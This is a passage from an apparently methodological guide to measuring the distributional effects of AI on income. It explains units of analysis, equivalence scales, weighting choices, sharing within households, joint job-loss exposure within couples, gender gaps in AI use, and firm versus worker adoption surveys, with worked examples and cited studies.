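The CBO's 2022 report still counted persons and ranked them by size-adjusted household income. The Census Bureau's best-known figure is median household income, before tax and unadjusted for household size. Elwell and colleagues note that the bureau uses size-adjusted income in its more detailed analysis. Renwick and Short (2014) explain in *Examining the Middle Class in the United States* that the bureau's two poverty measures treat unmarried couples differently. The official measure pools the income of people related by birth, marriage or adoption, while the supplemental measure also includes unmarried partners and their children. For wealth, the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial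 Accounts count households.

| Official series | Who is assumed to share | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| CBO income distribution | Household | Person |
| Census Bureau headline median income | Household | Household |
| Official poverty rate | Relatives living together | Person |
| Supplemental poverty rate | Relatives living together, unmarried partners and their children | Person |
| Federal Reserve distribution of wealth | Household | Household |

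None of these series uses the tax unit, so comparing new results from tax returns with an official baseline can show a change that never happened. For 2014, the Piketty and Saez figure for the top 1 percent is 4.8 points higher than the CBO's. Someone who used the CBO's figure as the "before" and a tax-unit figure as the "after" would find a large rise in inequality even if no income had changed.

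The slow decline of marriage is a minor problem for studies of AI that use a single series. In Auten and Splinter's comparison with the CBO, the effect of the choice of unit on the top share grew by 1.9 percentage points in 35 years, or about 0.05 points a year. At that rate, it would add about 0.2 points between 2022 and 2026. A tax-unit series can therefore be good enough to detect a large change in top incomes over a few years, provided that tax law and filing rules haven't changed.

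Living arrangements can change faster if people lose their jobs to AI. Suppose a couple earns $90,000 and their adult daughter, who lives alone, earns $30,000. She loses her job to an AI system, finds part-time work for $12,000 and moves back in with her parents. Their combined income falls 15 percent, from $120,000 to $102,000, but average household income rises 70 percent, from $60,000 to $102,000, because two households have become one. Average income per tax unit falls 15 percent, from $60,000 to $51,000, and so does income per person, from $40,000 to $34,000.

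In this example the tax unit gives a better answer than the household, but it can exaggerate the effect of job losses on living standards. When one person in a home loses work, income from the others may make up for part of the loss. Elwell and colleagues found that in 2016 the market income of the median tax unit was still well below its 2007 level, while size-adjusted household market income for the median person had almost recovered.

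For most questions about living standards, it makes sense to combine income within the household and count each person once. An analyst who needs tax returns to measure the highest incomes can still group tax units so that each percentile contains the same number of people. For questions about whose pay AI has raised or lowered, the unit should be the individual worker, because one member's loss may not show in the household total if another member gets a raise.

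## Adjust for household size

Combined household income doesn't show how many people it has to support. A couple with children may have more money than someone who lives alone, but they also have more people to feed, clothe and house. Some of these costs, such as food, grow with every extra person, while others, such as the cost of a kitchen, barely change because the household shares it.

An equivalence scale gives each household a number that reflects its size and needs. The analyst divides household income by that number to get equivalised income, the amount that would give a person living alone the same standard of living. The analyst then assigns this figure to every member of the household, assuming that they share income equally.

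### How the scales work

The simplest scales depend only on the number of people:

equivalised income = household income / (number of members)^θ

The exponent θ sets how fast needs are assumed to grow with household size. If θ is 0, income is not adjusted, which assumes that any number of people can live as cheaply as one. If θ is 1, the result is income per person, which assumes that living together saves nothing. The usual compromise is 0.5, which divides income by the square root of household size and so assumes that four people need twice as much as one.

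Other scales distinguish adults from children. The OECD-modified scale counts 1 for the first adult, 0.5 for each further person aged 14 or over, and 0.3 for each younger child. Its main user is Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, while the OECD itself now uses the square root of household size. Ireland's statistics office uses weights of 0.66 and 0.33 instead of 0.5 and 0.3, which closely follow the extra welfare payments for dependants. The three bodies therefore use different scales for Ireland, as Regan and Kakoulidou (2025) point out in *How important are the unit of analysis and equivalence scales...?*

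Suppose a single person has $60,000 and a couple with two young children has $110,000. The single person's divisor is 1 on every scale, so only the family's figure changes.

| Scale | Family's divisor | Family's equivalised income | Richer household |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | 1 | $110,000 | Family |
| Square root (θ = 0.5) | 2 | $55,000 | Single person |
| OECD-modified | 2.1 | $52,400 | Single person |
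| Per person (θ = 1) | 4 | $27,500 | Single person |

If one of the parents gets a raise because of AI, the raise goes to the richer household under the first convention and to the poorer household under the other three. Two analysts using the same payroll records could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI had widened or narrowed the gap between these households.

The size of the raise also matters. If the family earns $12,000 more, its adjusted income is $61,000 on the square-root scale, which is more than the single person's, but $58,100 on the OECD-modified scale, which is still less.

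### Why spending data can't settle the scale

One way to build a scale is to list what each kind of household needs and add up the prices. *Household Equivalence Scales* (2002) describes how Brian Easton did this in the early 1970s by repricing a New York scale for New Zealand. He had to use a good deal of judgement about which goods to include. The new scale was quite different from the original, partly because housing, health and education were relatively cheaper in New Zealand. So a scale from one country is unlikely to suit another, and a change in relative prices can make a country's own scale out of date. For example, AI that made tutoring much cheaper would reduce the cost of a child relative to an adult.

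Another method compares what households buy. An analyst might treat a family and a single person as equally well off if they spend the same share of their income on food. But spending records don't show that equal food shares mean equal living standards.

A family's purchases, whether of food or anything else, can show that it prefers one basket of goods to another, but not whether a member of that family is as well off as a single person with $55,000, because no purchase involves that comparison. Two economists could agree on what households of each size would buy at every income and still disagree about whether the family's $110,000 is equivalent to $55,000 or $40,000 for one person.

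To derive a scale from purchases, the analyst must also make an assumption about well-being. Blackorby and Donaldson (1993), in *Adult-equivalence scales and the economic implementation of interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, identify the assumption behind scales that use the same divisor at every income. If two households are equally well off, they must remain so when both incomes change by the same percentage. For example, if a family with $110,000 is as well off as a single person with $55,000, then a family with $1.1 million must be as well off as a single person with $550,000. This assumption is convenient for statisticians but may not be true.

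Spending can also reflect unfairness within a family. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives the example of girls who consume less than boys. The girls may need less, or their families may discriminate against them, and a scale estimated from their consumption would be the same in either case.

The methods give quite different answers. In a survey of scales in use in the 1980s, Buhmann and colleagues found that those designed to identify vulnerable groups had an average θ of 0.72, while those inferred from consumption averaged 0.36. The family in the example has an adjusted income of about $40,500 with the first figure and about $66,800 with the second. So even among scales in actual use, the choice of scale can make the family poorer or richer than the single person.

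### How much the choice changes the results

Britain's statistics office once said that the choice among common scales did not appear crucial. Coulter, Cowell and Jenkins (1992) disputed this in *Equivalence Scale Relativities and the Extent of Inequality and Poverty*. They found that as θ rises from 0 to 1, measured inequality first falls and then rises.

*Inequality Measures, Equivalence Scales and Adjustment for Household Size and Composition* (Figini, 1998) shows why with an example of four households. They have one, two, three and five members, and the larger ones have more income. The last column gives the coefficient of variation, a measure of inequality equal to the standard deviation divided by the mean, with each person counted once.

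| θ | One person | Two people | Three people | Five people | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 26 | 35 | 0.324 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 14.6 | 18.7 | 21.6 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 8.7 | 7 | 0.137 |

Raising θ narrows the gaps at first, because the households with the most income are also the largest, so their adjusted incomes fall the most. By θ = 0.6, the five-person household ranks below the three-person one. At θ = 1, the original order is completely reversed and the gaps are growing again.

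Figini found the same U-shaped pattern in survey data from Ireland, Italy, Britain and the United States. In the American data for 1991, the Gini coefficient was 0.345 with no adjustment, 0.337 when income was divided by the square root of household size, and 0.374 per person. The British figures for the same year were 0.357, 0.341 and 0.362. Britain was therefore more unequal than the United States with no adjustment or with the square root, but less unequal per person.

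The U shape also explains why researchers often find that the choice of scale hardly matters. Most popular scales are equivalent to a θ of about 0.5 or 0.6, near the bottom of the curve, where it is fairly flat. *Unique Equivalence Scales*, a paper from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives this as the reason its inequality measures changed little between scales with different values of θ. The findings agree partly because analysts choose similar scales.

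This U-shape doesn't always appear, though. Jenkins and Cowell (1994), in *Parametric Equivalence Scales and Scale Relativities*, stress that the pattern may depend on the measure of inequality. It also depends on the weights for adults and children. Creedy and Scutella (2003), in *The Role of the Unit of Analysis in Tax Policy Reform Evaluations*, used Australian data and a scale that weighted each extra adult at 0.56 and each child at 0.32 before applying θ. Inequality fell as θ rose all the way to 1, because the divisor never grew large enough for inequality to start rising.

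Figini found that a higher weight for children increases inequality, while a higher weight for additional adults reduces it. Households with high total incomes tend to have many adults, and children are more concentrated in households with lower incomes. In Ireland in 1987, households in the top tenth averaged 3.9 adults and 1.6 children, compared with 2.2 adults and 2.6 children in the third tenth from the bottom. Creedy and Sleeman (2005), in *Adult equivalence scales, inequality and poverty*, examine mathematically the weight for children and the correlation between household size and equivalised income. They also use New Zealand household spending data to test how sensitive inequality and poverty are to the scale.

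Poverty rates are much more sensitive than the Gini coefficient. Regan and Kakoulidou applied five scales to Irish incomes after taxes and benefits, and counted people as at risk of poverty if their equivalised income was below 60 percent of the median. Four of the scales gave these results for 2019:

| Measure | Irish national scale | OECD-modified | Square root | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
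| Gini coefficient, each household counting once | 0.314 | 0.318 | 0.326 | 0.328 |
| Poverty rate, everyone | 14.8% | 15.9% | 15.8% | 20.2% |
| Poverty rate, children | 18.9% | 18.4% | 17.3% | 34.9% |
| Poverty rate, older people | 8.1% | 19.4% | 23.3% | 5.8% |

Dividing household income by the square root of household size, rather than by the number of people, quadruples the poverty rate for older people and halves it for children. Irish people over 60 lived in households of 1.8 people on average, and children in households of 4.3. A scale that assumes large savings from living together raises the equivalised incomes of big households. This raises the median, and the poverty line with it, but not the income of a pensioner living alone.

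The Gini coefficient changes less because, as Regan and Kakoulidou found, using a different equivalence scale mostly reorders households near the poverty line and leaves the order of the middle and top largely unchanged. Changing the unit of analysis has a larger effect. Under the Irish national scale, counting tax units instead of households raises the 2019 Gini coefficient from 0.314 to 0.348.

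Even trends can depend on the scale. Between 2017 and 2018, the poverty rate for older people in the Irish estimates doubled from 9.1 to 18.2 percent on the OECD-modified scale, but rose only from 7.6 to 8.0 percent on the national one. Many pensioners probably had incomes close to the poverty line, so a small shift put them below it. Anyone who wants to know whether AI has made pensioners or children poorer should therefore try several scales before reporting a result.

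The choice of scale may affect the measured change in overall inequality less than it affects the level. In the invented economy of ten adults, with each adult counting once, the raises from AI increased the Gini coefficient from 0.15 to 0.19 with no adjustment, from 0.08 to 0.13 with the square root, and from 0 to 0.05 per person. The starting level depends entirely on the scale, since everyone had the same pay, but the increase is 0.04 or 0.05 each time. The change is similar across scales only if the analyst keeps the same scale throughout each comparison. It can also differ when whether the gainers started out rich or poor depends on the scale, as it does for the family with $110,000.

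### Counting persons or equivalent adults

After dividing by the scale, the analyst can count each household once, once for each member, or in proportion to its divisor, which is its number of "equivalent adults". On the square-root scale, a family of four counts as 1, 4 or 2. In symbols, if household i has equivalised income zᵢ and weight wᵢ, the average is

average = (sum of wᵢzᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

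where wᵢ is 1, the number of members, or the number of equivalent adults.

Counting persons, though it seems the obvious choice, can make measured inequality fall when money moves from a poorer household to a richer one. Glewwe (1991) demonstrated this in *Household equivalence scales and the measurement of inequality*.

Suppose a single worker earns $20,000, a family of four has $44,000, and three other families of four have $120,000 each. On the square-root scale, their equivalised incomes are $20,000, $22,000 and $60,000. An AI system then makes the single worker's skills less valuable and those of a parent in the $44,000 family more valuable, so the worker's pay falls by $10,000 and the parent's rises by $10,000. The single worker now has an equivalised income of $10,000, and each member of the family has one of $27,000.

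The poorest person in this economy has lost half their income to people who were already better off. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.164 to 0.158 if each person counts once, but rises from 0.183 to 0.191 if each equivalent adult counts once.

The scale itself produces this result. Taking $10,000 from the single worker lowers one person's equivalised income by $10,000. Giving it to a family of four raises four people's equivalised incomes by $5,000 each, or $20,000 in total, and brings all four closer to the twelve people at the top. With equivalent-adult weights, the family counts as only two people, so its total gain is $10,000, the same as the worker's loss.

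Shorrocks (2004), in *Inequality and Welfare Evaluation of Heterogeneous Income Distributions*, traces the paradox to a conflict between two principles. The first is that inequality should rise whenever income moves from someone worse off to someone better off. The second is that inequality should stay the same when one person is replaced by another with the same standard of living but different circumstances. Shorrocks proves that, apart from exceptional cases, no measure can satisfy both.

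Equivalent-adult weights satisfy the first principle but violate the second, because someone who lives alone counts for more than an equally well-off member of a family. Person weights do the opposite. Shorrocks recommends person weights for studies of living standards and equivalent-adult weights for studies of the distribution of money income. Other economists prefer equivalent-adult weights in general, and Creedy and Scutella conclude that a neutral analyst should report results using both.

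In practice the two usually give similar results. Bönke and Schröder compared them for 20 European countries and found a lower Gini coefficient with person weights in all but Poland and Russia. The difference for the United Kingdom on the square-root scale was only 0.004, but such gaps made some countries, including Ireland and Spain, swap places in the ranking.

The weights can matter more for judging a policy. Creedy and Scutella simulated replacing Australia's benefits and income tax with a basic income and a flat tax of 54 percent. Inequality fell whichever way they weighted households. But the reform improved social welfare, a measure that combines average income with inequality, only for some combinations of weights and assumptions about how strongly society dislikes inequality.

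Person weights are still the better default for measuring the gains from AI. But if analysts find that AI reduced inequality while moving pay from single workers to larger families, they should check the result with equivalent-adult weights.

### The objection from Apps and Rees

All of these scales start from the household's total income. Apps and Rees (2021) argue in *Inequality measurement and tax/transfer policy* that ranking households this way is a mistake, because it leads to support for tax and benefit policies that significantly disadvantage second earners and low- to middle-income households.

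Two couples each have two young children and a household income of $110,000. In the first couple, one parent earns all the money and the other looks after the children. In the second, each parent earns $55,000 and they pay for childcare. Every equivalence scale assigns the two families the same living standard, although the parent at home in the first provides childcare and many hours of other unpaid work that the second family must buy or do without.

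This affects tax policy because people commonly think that households with equal living standards should pay equal tax. If total income measures living standards, this principle is a reason to tax couples jointly. Under a joint system with rising rates, the second earner's first dollar is taxed at the rate the partner's income has already reached, which reduces the second earner's incentive to take a job.

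Defenders of equivalence scales can answer that a government can tax each person's earnings separately and still use household income to see who is poor. They can also point out that individual earnings alone would make the parent at home look destitute. And the example shows a flaw in the definition of income, which an analyst could correct by subtracting childcare costs or adding a value for unpaid work before applying the scale.

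Valuing unpaid work requires records of how people spend their time and an assumption about what an hour at home is worth, and most income statistics include neither. So Apps and Rees are right that households with equal equivalised incomes can have unequal living standards, but their argument doesn't show that unadjusted income would be a better measure.

The objection matters for measuring gains from AI whenever working hours change. If a mother earns $10,000 more because AI has made each hour of her work more valuable, her family is clearly better off. If she earns it by working ten more hours a week, the family has the same increase in equivalised income but less of her time. Analysts should record hours as well as pay to distinguish these cases.

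### Comparing surveys of AI use by income

Surveys of AI use often report results by income, but not all of them adjust for household size. Two American surveys from early 2026 show how much this matters. Both interview individual adults, but they use different methods to rank those adults by income.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,000 adults with the polling company Ipsos in March and April. It sorted weekly users of each AI service by household income, without adjusting for household size or local prices. Among users of the chatbot Claude, 79.8 percent had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 60.3 percent for ChatGPT and 36.5 percent for Meta AI. The figure for all US adults was 50 percent, based on Census Bureau data.

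These are shares of users, which readers can easily mistake for rates of use. Because half of all adults are in the top bracket, the ratio of the two groups' shares equals the ratio of their rates. For ChatGPT, 60.3 divided by 39.7 is about 1.5, so adults in households with $100,000 or more were about one and a half times as likely to use it as everyone else. For Claude the ratio is about 4, but the sample had only 201 Claude users, and Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to more than 5.

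Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and adjusted their family incomes first for local prices and then for household size. The price adjustment treats $40,200 in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, as equal to $59,100 in San Francisco. The size adjustment converts each income to its equivalent for a household of three. Pew then classes adults as middle-income if their adjusted income is between two-thirds and twice the median, or about $51,900 to $155,600.

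The next table shows where four households fall in both systems, assuming average local prices and a square-root scale for Pew's second adjustment. The scale converts income to its three-person equivalent by dividing it by the square root of the household's size and multiplying by the square root of 3.

| Household | Epoch AI bracket | Income scaled to three people | Pew tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single person, $60,000 | $50,000–$75,000 | $103,900 | Middle |
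| Single person, $95,000 | $75,000–$100,000 | $164,500 | Upper |
| Couple with two children, $55,000 | $50,000–$75,000 | $47,600 | Lower |
| Couple with two children, $110,000 | $100,000 or more | $95,300 | Middle |

On these assumptions, Pew's upper tier starts at about $89,800 for someone living alone and $179,700 for a family of four. The single person with $95,000 is in that tier but below Epoch AI's top bracket, while the family with $110,000 is in Epoch AI's top bracket but Pew's middle tier.

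Epoch AI's brackets are fine for comparing services because they are the same for each one. They show that Claude's users come from higher-income households than Meta AI's users, but they are weaker evidence that Claude's users have a higher standard of living. Three housemates who earn $40,000 each can together fall into the top bracket, and $110,000 in San Francisco buys only about as much as $93,000 does at average prices. If Claude is especially popular with people who share homes in expensive cities, adjusting for household size and local prices would narrow the gap.

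Subtracting a percentage in one survey from a percentage in the other would be a mistake. "Upper income" and "$100,000 or more" describe different people, and the share of Claude users who have high incomes is a different quantity from the share of high-income people who use AI. Both surveys can show the same direction, for example that use rises with income, but if they show income gaps of different sizes, the difference could come entirely from how they group people.

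Someone with the individual responses could make the two surveys comparable by applying the same scale and price index to both. If they don't want to choose a scale, they can compare only people in households of the same size and composition, such as adults who live alone. Any given scale divides all of those incomes by the same number, so the choice of scale can't change their ranking.

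## Decide how gains are divided inside a household

Adjusting household income for household size doesn't show how members divide the money. Most statistics assume an equal split, because surveys and tax returns seldom record who gets to spend it.

The simplest alternative is to assign income to whoever earns it. This works well for wages but less well for rent from a jointly owned flat, and it assigns no income to children. Economists can also try to estimate what each member consumes, which requires better data and stronger assumptions.

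### One raise, counted three ways

Suppose one partner in a couple earns $120,000 and the other earns $20,000. AI makes the first partner's work more valuable and adds $20,000 to that salary. The table ignores taxes.

| Way of counting | Before | After | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual earnings | $120,000 and $20,000 | $140,000 and $20,000 | One person, by 17% |
| Equal split | $70,000 each | $80,000 each | Two people, by 14% each |
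| Household total | $140,000 | $160,000 | One household, by 14% |

If each partner is assigned their own earnings, the raise widens the gap between them from $100,000 to $120,000 and increases their Gini coefficient from 0.36 to 0.38. If their combined earnings are split equally, the gap is zero both before and after the raise.

If AI had added the $20,000 to the lower salary instead, the last two rows would be the same. But the partners' earnings would be $120,000 and $40,000, and the Gini coefficient between them would fall to 0.25. An analyst who splits incomes equally therefore can't tell whether AI is widening or narrowing pay gaps within couples. The difference matters if the couple separates, because each partner leaves with their own salary.

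Individual earnings can understate how well a low-paid partner lives. Assuming that partners split income equally can overstate it, because the other partner may keep most of a raise.

### Inferring each person's share from clothing

Economists use collective models of the household to study what happens between these extremes. The older "unitary" model treats a household as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. A collective model gives each member their own preferences and assumes that some rule divides the household's resources, as if each member received a share and then spent it as they liked. *Women's Power in the Household* (Jayachandran and Voena, 2025) reviews both approaches, along with models of bargaining between partners.

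Nobody observes how a household divides its resources, but some purchases give clues. Many spending surveys record men's, women's and children's clothes separately, whereas a bag of rice could be for anyone in the home. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Child Poverty in Consumption* (Aminjonov, Bargain and Colacce, 2025) uses spending on clothes to estimate the division in 45 countries, most of them low- or middle-income.

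Comparing the amounts spent on clothes would be misleading. A woman may buy more clothes than her husband because she cares more about them, even if she controls less money. The method instead compares how clothing budgets change between poorer and richer households. For each group i (men, women or children), the model is

Wᵢ = ηᵢ × (αᵢ + ε × log of resources per person in group i)

The survey records Wᵢ, the fraction of the household's spending that goes on clothes for that group. The group's share of the household's resources, ηᵢ, is unknown. The term αᵢ allows for different tastes in clothing, and ε measures how the share of a person's own budget spent on clothes changes as that person gets richer.

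If ε is the same for everyone and the shares don't depend on how much the household spends, then higher spending changes each Wᵢ in proportion to ηᵢ. The tastes drop out, which leaves

ηᵢ = (change in Wᵢ) / (sum of the changes for all groups)

For example, take households with one man, one woman and one child. As total spending rises, suppose the fraction spent on men's clothes goes up by 0.5 percentage points, on women's by 0.4 and on children's by 0.1. The man then has 50 percent of the resources, the woman 40 percent and the child 10 percent.

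The result depends on the two assumptions. Aminjonov and colleagues relaxed the one about spending by letting shares differ between the richer and poorer halves of each country, and their main findings held. For the assumption about ε, they cite a test on data from Bangladesh in which researchers could observe the real shares. The test tended not to reject the assumption for clothing. Clothing spending can also understate what children get, because younger children may wear their siblings' old clothes.

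Aminjonov and colleagues also checked their estimates against the number of children who weigh too little for their height. Countries where the model estimates a smaller share for each child have more such children, even after allowing for household poverty. The same pattern appears across about 31,000 households in seven countries, but there the estimated shares and household poverty together explain only about 1 percent of the variation, so the check gives the method mild support.

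*Intrahousehold Inequality* (Chiappori and Meghir, 2014) shows how to infer the sharing rule from data on consumption and labour supply, rather than from clothing alone. With either kind of data, though, a person's share of the household's money leaves out other things that matter to them, such as free time.

### How much inequality household data miss

Household averages miss any inequality between members. One way to measure it without a model is to record what each person eats. Haddad and Kanbur (1989) did this with data from the Philippines in *How serious is the neglect of intrahousehold inequality?* They found that 30 to 40 percent of all inequality in calorie intake lay within households, as Klasen and Lahoti (2021) report in *How Serious is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality in Multidimensional Poverty*.

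Haddad and Kanbur concluded that ignoring differences within households seriously distorts measured levels of inequality and poverty but has much less effect on comparisons between social groups. Comparisons between men and women were an exception. Klasen and Lahoti found that women were poorer than men on some individual measures, which reversed the ranking from household data.

Klasen and Lahoti found something similar in India in 2012, using an index that combines several kinds of deprivation. When they assessed each person separately, the poverty rate was 14 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the gap almost disappeared when they assessed whole households. Inequality within households made up 30 percent of total inequality.

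The figure for Senegal is lower. In *Inequality, Poverty and the Intra-Household Allocation of Consumption in Senegal*, De Vreyer and Lambert (2020) used a survey from 2006 and 2007 with 1,762 usable households, averaging about eight members. The survey divided each household into "cells" that partly manage their own budgets, such as a wife and her children. Interviewers recorded what anyone spent for the benefit of each cell, so if a father bought his daughter a dress, the spending counted towards her mother's cell.

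By this method, 14 percent of consumption inequality lay within households. That is probably an underestimate. Senegalese families often eat from one dish, so De Vreyer and Lambert had to assume that everyone at a meal ate the same amount, and they couldn't measure inequality within a cell. Because so much spending was common to the whole household, the method could have found at most about a third of inequality within households. Comparing the Senegalese and Philippine figures therefore doesn't show that Senegalese families share more equally.

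Counting differences in consumption within households raised Senegal's Gini coefficient from 0.47 to almost 0.50. The poverty rate, however, was about 43 percent, close to the result of an ordinary household survey a few months earlier. Interviewing several members uncovered spending that the head of the household didn't know about, which raised average consumption by 15 percent and lowered measured poverty. Accounting for unequal division raised measured poverty again by about as much. It also changed who was counted as poor, since nearly 14 percent of households above the poverty line contained at least one poor cell, or subgroup of members.

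Aminjonov and colleagues estimate that women in the 45 countries they study receive 18.8 percent less than men on average. At a poverty line of $3.20 a day, 29.5 percent of women are poor, compared with 18.5 percent of men. The gap is statistically significant in favour of men in 23 countries and in favour of women in Mexico and Panama.

The estimated share of inequality that lies within households ranges from 13 to 32 percent, depending on the inequality index and on assumptions about children. The highest estimate assumes that a child needs 60 percent as much as an adult. The lowest assumes that a child needs 45 percent as much and that siblings share many goods, so a small share for children looks less unfair. The choice of equivalence scale therefore affects the results even when the analyst doesn't assume equal sharing within households.

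*Measuring Global Inequality* (Jolliffe, Lakner and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary conference draft by World Bank economists, tests how much assumptions about sharing within households could matter worldwide. It applies different sharing rules to surveys from 165 countries. Some of these rules treat part of what a household buys, such as housing and heating, as something all members enjoy in full.

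| Rule for dividing consumption | Global Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Equal division, no shared goods | 0.620 |
| Everyone reaches a national poverty line if the household can afford it, and one member gets the rest | 0.694 |
| Equal division, with shared goods | 0.561 |
| Shared goods for all, and one member gets everything else | 0.625 |

The first and last figures are almost identical, although they describe very different families. In the last case, shared goods make large, poor households better off, but unequal division makes most of their members worse off, and the two effects nearly cancel. These rules are thought experiments and not estimates of how families behave, but they show that the standard Gini coefficient could be too high or too low.

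Evidence from poor countries may not apply in the places where AI has spread fastest. Aminjonov and colleagues found smaller gaps between women and men in richer countries, and their sample doesn't include the United States or western Europe. But Lise and Seitz (2011), in *Consumption Inequality and Intra-household Allocations*, used a collective model to estimate individual consumption in the United Kingdom from 1968 to 2001 and found large differences within households. Assuming that couples divided consumption equally understated inequality at the start of that period by 50 percent, because large gaps between husbands' and wives' earnings led to large gaps in their consumption.

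Inequality between households then rose, while inequality within them fell by enough to offset the rise. People still quote the earlier figures from Lise and Seitz's 2007 working paper, in which the equal-division assumption understated the level of inequality by 30 percent and overstated its rise by almost two-thirds. The 2011 estimates replace these, but both versions imply that household data can exaggerate a rise in inequality between people.

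In the working paper, Lise and Seitz attributed the fall within households to wives bringing in a larger share of the income. If a partner's consumption depends on their share of earnings, a raise for the higher earner can leave the other partner no better off. Suppose the partner earning $20,000 consumes 40 percent of the couple's original $140,000, or $56,000. The higher earner's $20,000 raise reduces the lower earner's share of earnings from 14.3 to 12.5 percent. If the lower earner's share of consumption also falls, from 40 to 35 percent, they still consume $56,000 (35 percent of $160,000), although the equal-split figures would show them gaining $10,000.

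### When both partners are exposed to AI

A second salary protects a couple only if AI doesn't threaten it too. Suppose 100 couples, in which all 200 partners earn the same, lose 20 jobs to AI. The table compares random job losses with losses that always hit both partners.

| Result | Random losses | Both partners lose together |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
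| Couples with less income | 19 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Couples with no pay left | 1 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Gini coefficient, own pay | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gini coefficient, equal split | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Data on individual workers look the same in both cases. Even with an equal split, the Gini coefficient barely differs between the two, but one has ten times as many couples with no pay. Anyone studying job losses from AI should therefore report how many households have lost all their earnings, as well as the effect on overall inequality.

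Industrial robots are a useful precedent. *Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (2023) covers 14 countries between 2006 and 2018. Robots reduced the relative wages and employment of the groups most exposed to them, but had only minor effects on inequality in household income. Other household earnings, taxes and benefits offset most of these losses.

People exposed to robots also tended to live with others who were similarly exposed. *Automation and income inequality* (2023), a summary from the Polish research institute IBS, reports that this slightly amplified the shocks in most countries, though the effect was tiny compared with that of benefits. The two findings are compatible because a second income softens a loss even when partners do similar work, though less than it would if they did different work.

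No known study measures both partners' exposure to AI, and the closest evidence is a set of simulations for Ireland. In *Artificial intelligence and income inequality in Ireland*, Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) assumed in their central scenario that AI displaces 7 percent of jobs, raises wages for the remaining workers by 2.6 percentage points and adds 0.4 percentage points to the return on capital. They applied these changes to survey data and used a model of the Irish tax and welfare system to recalculate each household's income.

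Average household income fell. Middle- and higher-income households, whose members are more likely to do work that AI can take over, had the largest average losses. Taxes and welfare absorbed most of the loss for lower-income households and about half of it for the highest-income households. Inequality between households rose moderately in every scenario.

These results depend on who loses their job in the simulation. A presentation by Ireland's Department of Finance explains that the researchers set the number of losses in each occupation according to its exposure to AI, then picked the workers at random. Two partners in exposed occupations are therefore both at higher risk, but one partner's job loss doesn't make the other's more likely. In reality it might, for instance if both work for the same company, so the simulation could underestimate how many households lose all their pay.

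The effect on a household also depends on which partner loses work. If AI eliminated the $20,000 job in the earlier example, the couple's income would fall by 14 percent, compared with 86 percent if it eliminated the $120,000 job. Exposure to AI in Ireland tends to rise with earnings, so the higher earner may often be at greater risk.

When one partner loses income, the other might work more to make up for it, which economists call the added worker effect. A 2026 brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reports that partners respond this way only at some income levels, which makes the effect hard to detect. The bank explains elsewhere that the effect is also hard to detect because the same events often affect both partners. A recession that cuts both partners' pay can make it look as if neither tries to compensate for the other's loss. AI could create the same problem if it affects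 both partners' occupations at once.

Savings are another form of protection. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates 356 occupations on a combination of characteristics that help people cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million US workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with an above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, mainly in clerical and administrative work, were highly exposed and had little capacity to adapt, because of factors such as low savings, older age or narrow skills. Women made up 86 percent of this group, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

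That is about 5.2 million women, but the figure doesn't measure how many households would be in trouble. Because the index scores occupations, a single clerk with two children gets the same score as a clerk married to a surgeon. To find out who is most vulnerable, researchers would need to match workers to their partners and include the partner's pay and exposure to AI.

### Differences in AI use between women and men

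Household data also hide differences in who uses AI. Suppose that in 100 couples, each with a man and a woman, 40 men and 30 women use it. If every woman who uses AI lives with a man who does too, 40 percent of households use AI. If no user lives with another user, 70 percent do. Neither figure shows that use is 10 percentage points higher among men than among women. The browsing records that Blank and colleagues used to study ChatGPT at home have this limitation.

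Surveys of individual workers avoid the need to decide how a household divides its gains. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), based on a 2024 survey of working conditions across Europe, documents a gender gap in the use of generative AI at work. It also finds that an occupation's exposure to AI strongly predicts whether someone uses it. Since men and women often do different jobs, an analyst should report the gap both overall and among people in similarly exposed jobs. The gap within similar jobs helps to show whether something other than occupation, such as less training or less encouragement from managers, is holding one group back.

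More use doesn't necessarily mean more gain, so the next step is to compare the pay of men and women who use AI with that of similar people who don't. Equal-split data can't show this difference within couples of a man and a woman, because the method assigns both partners the same income. If AI raised only men's pay, their wives would appear to gain just as much, and any gender gap in the data would come from people in other living arrangements.

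An analyst with individual records should keep each person's earnings and a link to their partner, and publish the gains calculated both with and without the assumption that partners share their earnings. Readers can then see how much of the apparent spread of gains comes from that assumption.

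## Decide whether to count firms or the people who work in them

Surveys of employers and surveys of workers give very different estimates of how far AI has spread. At the end of 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, 41 percent of US workers used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) for their jobs, and 78 percent of workers had an employer that used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares these figures. They count different things, and they come from three surveys with different respondents and questions.

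### The surveys behind the figures

The 18 percent comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and contacts each panel every 12 weeks. Only about one business in ten responds. The survey leaves out farms and businesses without employees.

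Bick, Blandin and Deming publish the 41 percent figure in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The figure comes from their Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64.

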